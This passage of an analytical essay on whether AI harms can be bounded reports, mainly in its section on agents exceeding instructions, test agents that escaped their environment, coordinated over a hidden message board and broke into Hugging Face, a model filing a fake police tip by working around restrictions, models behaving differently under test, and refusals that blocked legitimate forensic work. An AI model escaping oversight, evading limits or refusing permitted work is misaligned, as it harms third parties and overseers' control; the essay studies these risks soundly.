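Now suppose that all the agents run the same model, and that the only cause of deletions is a flaw triggered by a rare event, such as a supplier sending every shop dates in an unusual format. If the event happens on one day in a hundred, the average is still ten deletions a day (0.01 × 1,000), but all thousand shops lose their catalogues on the day it happens and none do on other days.

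A repair company that could restore 50 catalogues a day would almost never fall behind if errors were independent. After the shared failure, 950 shops would still be waiting at the end of the first day. The formula for expected harm doesn't capture this difference if it treats every lost catalogue as equally harmful, because losses often get worse as they accumulate.

The shared flaw is also harder to find. Someone who watched all thousand shops for 30 days would see about 300 deletions if the errors were independent. With the shared flaw, they would have a 74% chance (0.99^30) of seeing none.

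Real cases fall in between, since shops use different prompts and models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another, as the cheating agents in Vaid's experiments did.

### Attackers and defenders

The offence-defence balance describes whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders as well as attackers, because a company has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

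Giving attackers and defenders the same tool does not keep the balance between them steady. Suppose a program has 20 flaws. Defenders search first, find each flaw with probability *p*, and repair the ones they find. Attackers then search with an equally good tool and find each remaining flaw with probability *p*. If the searches are independent, the attackers can expect to find 20 × (1 − *p*) × *p* unrepaired flaws.

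| Chance that a search finds each flaw | Working flaws the attackers can expect to find |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 0.2 |

In this example, better tools help the attackers at first and the defenders later. In practice, a flaw that is easy for one side to find is usually easy for the other, so their searches are not independent and whoever searches first has an advantage. That is a good reason to give defenders early access to a new model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

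But the example also assumes that defenders repair every flaw before attackers exploit it. The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) quotes Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi, who says that AI has made weaknesses easy to find while repairs still happen at human speed. The time needed for a repair also varies by field. A software company can send one to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute.

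### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The previous record was $1.5 billion, stolen from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The FBI blamed the same North Korean group for both thefts, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). North Korea denies taking part in the Binance theft.

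The theft shows how quickly a large loss can happen online. Cybernews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 billion attack* reports that Binance detected the attack and rushed to lock its systems, but the hackers were still taking money nearly four hours after the first withdrawal. Binance also said that it had blocked 57 suspected North Korean threats earlier in the year, but one successful attack was enough to cause this loss.

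AI's part in the theft is disputed. The National reported the day after the theft that there was no evidence the hackers had used AI. Binance said in its initial report, published on 3 November, that the hackers had been preparing since June, partly by deceiving employees. But it also said that on 20 October they used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two more engineers' systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026).

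Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the use of Binance's internal AI tool the new element in the hack and says the other steps did not require a language model, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*. Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security, an AI security company, thinks North Korea had hackers who could have carried out the theft before AI, but says AI tools now allow many more groups to attempt something similar, Yaffe-Bellany and Volz report in *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*.

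The Bybit theft supports Saxe's first point because it took place more than a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Binance case is not evidence for the second, because the suspects are among the most experienced cryptocurrency thieves. Analysts at Chainalysis noticed thousands of rapid transactions that seemed designed to hide the money and took them as a sign of automation, but an ordinary script could also have produced them.

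AI's marginal contribution to the theft could therefore range from very little to most of the $6.3 billion. The hackers had already got past several defences without the internal tool, so they might well have found another way to the engineers' systems. Nobody outside the investigation can tell how much longer that would have taken, or whether Binance would have caught them first.

The case is more useful as evidence about access. If the tool mattered, it was because of what it could reach inside Binance, which a test of the model alone would not have revealed.

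Binance covered its customers' losses from its own funds, and other companies helped freeze close to $3 billion within a day. By then, however, the hackers had moved $2.4 billion to where no issuer of digital coins could freeze it, according to the analytics firm TRM Labs. Refunds also would not undo the harm if the money helps pay for North Korea's nuclear weapons, as Help Net Security says money from such thefts is widely believed to do.

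Changpeng Zhao, Binance's co-founder, said after the theft that AI "has not made defense a lot easier," according to Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier*. Zhao is a shareholder in a company that had just failed to defend itself, so his remark is weak evidence about whether AI generally helps attackers more than defenders.

### Novices in a laboratory

A dangerous virus would spread by itself, so making one even once could be enough to cause a catastrophe. People fear that a language model could give untrained people skills that only trained biologists have now. Models do very well on written biology tests, but these tests don't measure whether someone with a model's help could do the laboratory work.

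Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a type of virus that is not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous requests.

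Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a novice would have had trouble spotting the errors.

With only nine successes in total, however, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with models and 12% of those without would succeed. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

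The group with models did slightly better on measures of partial progress. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

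The upper end of that range is one of the closest things this field has to a bound. It implies that a mid-2025 model is unlikely to multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by more than about 2.6. It does not cover trained biologists, who could recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a worst case, because newer models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them.

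Developers' ratings of newer models are less reassuring than the trial. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. These ratings are compatible with the trial, because a company can decide that a model needs stronger precautions without measuring how much it helps a novice in a laboratory.

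Several physical obstacles would remain even if a model gave perfect advice. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, so they did not have to buy anything or set up a laboratory in secret. They also did not have to combine the separate tasks into one continuous process. A real attacker would have to do all of this, and could fail or attract attention at each step. The evidence for large-scale harm by this route is therefore weaker than for cyberattack, although the possible harm is much greater.

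### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be taking a security test on OpenAI's computers, separately and without internet access. Nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI gives its account of how long the problem lasted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

One agent left a message for other agents on 12 May, during training, and another agent reached the internet on 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people running a related security response in early July did not know that agents were using a shared service as a message board. Their repairs happened to erase the message board. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built a new one.

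The break-in at Hugging Face began around 11 July. Agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, a group of linked computers. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, about nine days after it began. By then, Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion on its own and announced it, without knowing who was responsible.

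METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and that about 700 had taken part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, and hundreds were using it within hours. The attack lasted six days (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*).

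The damage was modest by comparison. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the company's public models. OpenAI adds that agents copied some private test data to a public page. The attack did not help the agents on their test, because they were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the grading software did not make.

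One exchange shows how a group can weaken a single agent's caution. An agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without permission, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how goals passed along by other agents could lead an agent into unintended behaviour.

The test conditions were unusual, so the case is limited evidence about released products. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and allowed some of them far more computation than its customers get. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Kapoor and Narayanan interpret such incidents as largely ordinary security failures. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research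 organisation, makes the related point that the test environment was never truly sealed because it was connected to an outside service.

An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

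Hugging Face also used AI to detect the intrusion and reconstruct what had happened. The leading models it tried first refused to do some of the analysis because their safeguards, meant to hinder attackers, blocked work on malicious software, so the company switched to GLM, a Chinese model, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The attacking agents, by contrast, had been running with fewer safeguards than usual.

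In October 2026 Anthropic reported further cases, many of them involving government websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, posing as someone who might have information. Its instructions forbade it to create accounts or submit anything destructive but did not explicitly rule out forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

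An Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police through a website, which marked it as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic said that the newly reported incidents had "minimal real-world impact", which seems fair for this one. The delay is more worrying, because Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). An agent that filed one false report a minute for 72 days would file more than 100,000, though somebody would surely notice that many.

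Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). OpenAI also found that its agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. Because two companies that train their models separately reported much the same flaw, using models from both might protect a customer less than expected.

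The public record of such incidents is probably incomplete. Booth reports that laws in California and New York require AI companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. The White House has since told AI companies they must report security incidents, according to Khaleej Times.

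### Slow harm to institutions

Large harm could also build up without any incident to report. If courts, banks and government offices rely on AI for more and more of their decisions, their staff may gradually lose the ability to check those decisions or make them without help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes such a process, in which people permanently lose influence over their society while remaining alive and perhaps prosperous. It stresses that delegation alone would not lead to this, since people may keep the power to overrule or replace a system.

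*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument that AI could weaken people's leverage over governments and companies. Both have always needed people's work and consent, which gives people leverage when they strike, boycott or vote. If AI replaces much of that work, people may lose some of this leverage. The argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that this is happening. A developer would find it very hard to test for, because the harm could come from millions of answers that are each acceptable on their own.

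### What 272 experts expect

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

The experts rated only the risks they knew about, out of 24 kinds, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparably large damage to something like democracy or privacy.

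If organisations and governments took no additional precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" (cost-effective) precautions, both fell to about 12%. Environmental harm, unemployment and inequality, and the centralisation of power also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

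These figures cannot be added up to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, since 24 risks at 5% each would total 120%. That chance would be about 71% (1 − 0.95^24) if the risks were independent, but only 5% if all 24 occurred together or not at all. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they think the catastrophes are probably correlated. They warn readers not to conclude that the experts consider at least one catastrophe highly likely.

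The definition of catastrophe also matters. A loss of $100 billion is terrible, but much less so than a million deaths. Five years of American losses to internet crime at the 2025 rate would pass the $100 billion threshold, although AI would be responsible for only part of those losses and the experts may not have added them up this way. Still, some experts may have had expensive crime in mind while others were thinking of a pandemic.

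The panel may also have been unusually worried. Its members were specialists in AI risk, many of them volunteers, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have given probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse event, one that kills about 800 million people. However, the survey ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before the attack on Hugging Face, either of which might have raised the experts' estimates.

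These averages show that a large group of specialists takes premise 4 seriously, even for the next few years and even if governments and companies take sensible precautions. However, they are averages of personal judgements and do not establish bounds.

### How far the harm so far is from catastrophe

On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, the Binance theft would count as "severe", one level below catastrophic. The loss was about a sixteenth of the $100 billion threshold, and how much AI contributed to it is unknown. None of the agent incidents came close to that, and none is known to have killed anyone.

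*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that an incident becomes a permanent disaster in several stages, each of which needs its own evidence. Something has to go wrong and spread, people have to fail to stop it, and they then have to be unable to recover. The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for the early stages, since the behaviour spread to hundreds of agents and OpenAI took more than a week to discover what the agents had done. There is almost no evidence for the last stage, as Binance reopened and Hugging Face continued to operate.

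Luck may be part of the reason the agents did not do more damage. They had administrator access to parts of two companies' systems, which would have allowed much more. But they were looking for information about how a test was graded, and most of what they could have destroyed was irrelevant to that. Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

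Premise 4 concerns unlisted or untested behaviour that also does great harm, and no incident so far has clearly combined the two. The Binance theft was enormous, but theft by hackers is a widely listed danger. The OpenAI agents' behaviour surprised the company but did little lasting damage. The premise is only that such behaviour *could* do harm on a large scale. The events of 2026 make that easy to believe for losses in the billions of dollars, but for harm on the scale of a million deaths, the premise still rests mostly on argument and expert judgement.

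## Arguments that the concern is overstated

No AI system has come close to causing a million deaths, and many well-informed people think none will. Some reject one of the argument's five premises. Others could accept all five and still consider a disaster unlikely, since the conclusion is only that harms are hard to bound.

### Ability without power

Premise 5 is that nothing outside an AI system reliably caps the harm it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they distinguish ability from power, which they define as the capacity to change one's surroundings. A model might be capable of running a hospital ward, but it has no power over the patients until a hospital puts it in charge.

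Organisations usually take a long time to adopt a new technology. Researchers have to invent a method, then companies have to build products with it, and then people have to change how they work to use those products. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about risk, accepted their account of the economy in May 2026, when American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%.

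Slow adoption also gives people time to notice faults. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to a shop to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down. Nobody would give its successor an important job until it had behaved well in several minor ones.

This is a strong argument against predictions of sudden mass unemployment, but a much weaker one against concerns about AI-enabled crime. In their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that many things have to go right before AI becomes useful in the economy. A thief may need only one attempt to succeed, and so could use software that fails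 nine times out of ten, which no hospital could do.

Hacking also weakens the distinction between ability and power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used their hacking ability to get administrator access to some of its systems, although nobody had decided to give them that access.

The paperclip story has a different weakness, since it assumes that a system's behaviour in small jobs predicts its behaviour in large ones, while models increasingly detect tests and behave differently in them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internals. That is a real advantage, but one of their own examples is less encouraging. The software company Epic made a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. This was partly because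 one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals adopt complex models slowly, but the faulty model had still reached patients.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. This is true, but it weakens the argument from slow adoption less than it seems to, because that argument depends on the effects being delayed, whether or not AI resembles earlier technologies.

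### Specific risks instead of an endless list

Premise 2 is that nobody can list everything a general-purpose system can do and everything people will use it for. In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that AI safety researchers treat rogue agents as inherently catastrophic because they assume that an endless list of risks will follow. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather identify particular risks and deal with each. They put cyberattacks first, because agents can carry them out on their own, and also name biological weapons and military AI.

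One argument is that defenders can list the targets they need to protect instead of the behaviours they need to prevent. Nobody can list every message a model might write to trick an employee into revealing a password, but the message has to reach the employee, and the password has to give access to something. An email filter can block a suspicious message whether a person or a model wrote it. A company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders without knowing where a customer got the idea. The same defences would obstruct an agent that was acting against its developer's wishes. If the list of things worth protecting is fairly short, the difficulty of listing a model's possible behaviours in advance could matter much less than it appears to.

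Thompson's answer, as Kapoor and Narayanan report it, is that every general-purpose technology brings risks that people cannot infer from earlier ones, and that even AI's developers do not know its risks. If he is right, the list of targets will also have gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give an example in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, where they say that some effects of flattering chatbots surprised most observers. They mention "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that seem to grow out of long conversations with a chatbot. An email filter would not prevent this harm, because the user wanted the conversation.

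"Unknown even to developers" is probably too strong. Researchers had warned about flattery and emotional dependence years earlier, but they didn't know how many people would be affected or when. This uncertainty is also a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's approach, because dealing with risks one at a time requires knowing which to deal with first. In April 2025 they thought that automated searches for software flaws tended to help defenders more than attackers. By September 2026 they thought it plausible that better agents would upset that balance, and they called for urgent action. They had listed cyberattack as a risk all along but misjudged how soon it would matter.

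### Ordinary failures and early warnings

The incidents of 2026 are some of the best evidence for premises 4 and 5, so critics have tried to show that they were less remarkable than the headlines suggested. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in the Breakthrough Journal, compares them to test flights, in which pilots push a prototype to its limits to find out where it fails. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards before the attack on Hugging Face, and its training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. A Bloomberg editorial, which ran in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, blames flaws in oversight and engineering more than mysterious new abilities. It says companies can reduce these problems with known methods, such as better-sealed test environments and continuous monitoring.

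Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the attack. They also defend their continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still fairly harmless, so people can respond before it gets worse. The fierce public reaction to the 2026 incidents is consistent with this. If the hypothesis holds, developers have less need for a limit they can justify in advance, because they can correct mistakes as they go.

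The ordinariness of the failures is not very comforting, because a leading company's failure to use well-known safeguards is evidence for premise 5, that safeguards do not *reliably* cap the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan have accepted that they were too confident about companies' precautions. They also disagree with the security specialists who think thirty-year-old methods would be enough, and say that controlling agents will remain an unsolved problem without much more investment.

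The comparison with test flights is also imperfect. Test pilots usually fly where a crash won't hurt anyone else, while OpenAI's test ended up on another company's servers. The comparison doesn't fit the false murder tip either. A Claude model sent that tip to the Philadelphia police while inventing example tasks on ordinary web pages, a job nobody had designed to push the model to its limits.

The continuity hypothesis deserves more weight, but it depends on how quickly harm grows compared with the response. Suppose the worst AI incident this year costs $10 million and governments take three years to act on it. By then, the cost of the worst incident will have reached $80 million if it doubles every year, or $10 billion if it grows tenfold every year. Growth is continuous in both cases and the initial warning is the same, so governments cannot tell from that warning alone how fast they need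 to move.

Losses can also increase suddenly. The Binance theft was more than four times as large as any earlier cryptocurrency theft, although AI's role in it is disputed.

### Long chains of events

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, does not rule out that AI could wipe out humanity, but he told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that he puts the danger on a level with aliens landing tomorrow. He argues that people are treating a possibility as a probability, when almost anything is possible and we ignore most possibilities.

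The chain-of-events argument gives this complaint some structure. It is directed at premise 4, that unlisted or untested behaviour could do harm on a large scale. A catastrophe might require all five of these things to happen:

1. A model acquires a very dangerous ability.
2. A person or an agent starts to use it for harm.
3. The safeguards fail.
4. Nobody stops the harm while it is spreading.
5. Society cannot recover.

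A story can be believable at every step and still be very unlikely as a whole. Suppose it has five steps, each with a 30% chance of happening, which seems fairly pessimistic. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%.

The calculation is correct but easy to misuse, because the links are probably not independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that advanced AI will be easy to control, in which case each link has a 15% chance, and a 20% chance that it will be hard to control, in which case each link has a 90% chance.

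| Case | Chance of the case | Chance of each link | Chance of all five links |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is easy to control | 80% | 15% | 0.008% |
| AI is hard to control | 20% | 90% | 59% |
| Average of both | | 30% | 11.8% |

The average chance of each link is still 30%, since 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 90% = 30%. But the chance of a catastrophe is now 11.8%, almost fifty times as high as before. Once the first link has happened, we have reason to suspect that we are in the bad case, and the chance of the second link rises from 30% to 60%. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities has to estimate each link given that the earlier ones have happened. Estimating each link separately will usually give an answer that is too low.

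Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* makes a more careful version of the argument. It calculates a risk of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. In the table, the average risk is 11.8%, yet there is an 80% chance that the true risk is negligible, so Bates is right that the average describes neither case well. But expected harm should still be calculated from the average, and a one-in-five chance of the bad case is not reassuring.

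Some critics argue that people could step in at several points before an AI system caused a catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of this argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker responded to the threat of a malevolent, all-powerful computer by advising people not to build one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried. Others point out that an AI system would depend on people for electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy.

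Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints before anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at almost everything) are useful, and that the later ones are not. A system that could make money on financial markets and persuade people to help it might get past several checkpoints with the same skills, so its chances of passing them are correlated. But their conclusion about the later checkpoints follows partly from the definition, since people naturally couldn't stop a system that is better than them at almost everything. A less capable system might have much more trouble with the later checkpoints.

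Real routes to catastrophe share links, which supports the critics' case. If 20 independent routes each had a 0.24% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 4.7%. But if every route had to pass through the same final link, and that link had a 1% chance, the total could not exceed 1%, however many routes there were. A justified limit on the probability of one link shared by every route would therefore limit the probability of the whole catastrophe. The physicists who ruled out setting fire to the atmosphere had found such a link, because every version of the simple chain reaction needed fusion to release heat faster than the air lost it.

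In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026), who works at Pfizer, suggests that the time experiments take could limit how fast a superintelligent system could take over. Luuk lists six conditions for a fast takeover. The system would need enough knowledge and enough control over the world, and would have to get both within weeks. If it first had to invent a new physical technology, it would still have to wait for the results of its experiments.

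Luuk tested the idea with a simulation in which agents try out hypotheses one at a time. With probability β, an agent picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks one at random, and a proportion *r* of the hypotheses are useful. The chance that a test is useful is therefore

β + (1 − β)*r*

If half of all hypotheses are useful, a brilliant agent (β = 0.9) has a 0.95 chance of choosing a useful one and an ordinary agent (β = 0.1) has a 0.55 chance, so the brilliant agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If hardly any are useful, it is about nine times as fast, which is its maximum advantage. Each test takes the same time for both agents. When Luuk made the tests a hundred times as long to represent physical experiments, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital version.

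The ceiling depends on Luuk's assumptions. The simulation does not let an agent design a shorter experiment or run a thousand at once, which a cleverer agent might do. Still, the delay is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI system invents a new weapon over a weekend. The delay offers much less protection where no physical experiment is needed. Luuk accepts that purely digital domains are the main exception, and also describes a case in which a dangerous machine already exists and the system only has to get permission to use it.

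### Probabilities without a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that published estimates of the chance of human extinction by AI are little better than guesses. They see two ways to justify a probability. One is to count past cases, as an insurer does with crashes among similar drivers. The other is to calculate from theory, as astronomers do when they combine observations of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Human extinction by AI has no earlier cases to count and no reliable theory to calculate from, so forecasters are left with their personal judgement.

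Estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 3%, while the median for people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds, even after months of trying to persuade one another.

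A good forecasting record also does not show that someone's estimates of very small risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. Showing that the other forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and around a trillion with another. Someone could therefore be excellent at predicting elections and still overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold without anyone being able to tell from their record.

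Public estimates became much more alarming in autumn 2026. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Ball reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable" on British television. Ball complains that journalists rarely asked where such claims came from. In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, spoke of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

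Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies to both Hubinger and Christiano. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about an event with no precedent. Christiano's remark contains no figure, and a takeover need not kill everyone, so it is hard to say whether the two agree. Their views are evidence that people who know the technology well are frightened, but it would be a mistake to treat "more than 10%" as a measured probability.

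It would be equally mistaken to conclude that the risk is low. A bound is a justified upper limit, and methods that cannot justify a probability of 10% cannot justify a ceiling of 0.01% either. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar point, asking whether the uncertainty applies in both directions. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* adds that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably suggest a very low risk of extinction, but would reflect current systems and not the future ones that worry people. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the numbers, their point unintentionally gives the five-premise argument some support.

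They answer that the burden of proof is uneven, because a government that wants to restrict people's freedom owes them a justification, and a guess is not enough. They therefore leave possible underestimates out of their discussion. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the burden instead falls on those who would dismiss the danger, because the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. As a rough ceiling on acceptable risk, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about one per 10 million flights. Even the cautious forecasters' median of 0.38% is 38,000 times that rate.

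Price's comparison is very crude, since it sets a risk per flight against a risk over most of a century. His reasoning is also circular. He answers the objection that his principle would let anyone forbid anything by imagining a bad enough disaster by saying that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor say those probabilities have no basis.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. A rough guess may well justify research into a danger, which restricts nobody, without justifying a ban. Guesses can also improve with practice, at least for less extreme events. *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply from an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating beliefs as probabilities lets people see who has been right about AI's progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of that kind.

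### Harm that would have happened anyway

Critics of premise 4 argue that a model's marginal risk, the harm it adds, is small because attackers can already get similar help elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor expect terrorists, like most people, to find some use for language models, but say bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about such weapons is already widely available online. They add that existing defences, such as limits on access to dangerous materials, will also work against attackers who use AI.

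Some of the best evidence on AI and misuse supports the view that the concern is overstated. Novices with language models did no better at completing a set of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet, and most of the deceptive election fakes of 2024 would have been cheap to make without AI. Blaming AI for every crime in which a criminal used it will overestimate its effect.

Comparing a new model with "existing tools" can understate how much risk has accumulated, because those tools usually include last year's models. Suppose that each new model makes some attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. No single release would look alarming beside its predecessor, but after 20 releases the attack would be nearly seven times as likely to succeed (1.1^20 ≈ 6.7). A developer could avoid this problem by comparing every model with the tools available on some fixed date.

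A defence that works equally well against each attempt can still fail if AI increases the number of attempts. Suppose a screening system catches 99% of dangerous orders, and each order is an independent attempt. The chance that at least one gets through is about 10% with 10 attempts and 95% with 300.

The marginal risk argument also makes most sense when a person is choosing a tool. It is very little reassurance about harm that agents start themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not helping a criminal who might otherwise have used a different program. Without the agents there would have been no attack, so all of the harm was additional.

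### Motives and distraction

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX joined calls to slow down AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds the timing suspicious because public opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. In Lennard's view, talk of extinction gave executives a convenient way to avoid the harms AI was already causing. Lennard adds that the people who profit from AI are likely to profit from investment in AI safety too.

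None of this bears on the five premises, because a company's motive to exaggerate a danger doesn't determine whether the danger is real. Motives matter when we have only someone's word to go on, which is partly true of Hubinger's estimate. We have more than an interested party's word for the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim announced the break-in before it knew who was responsible, and two outside organisations investigated the agents' behaviour.

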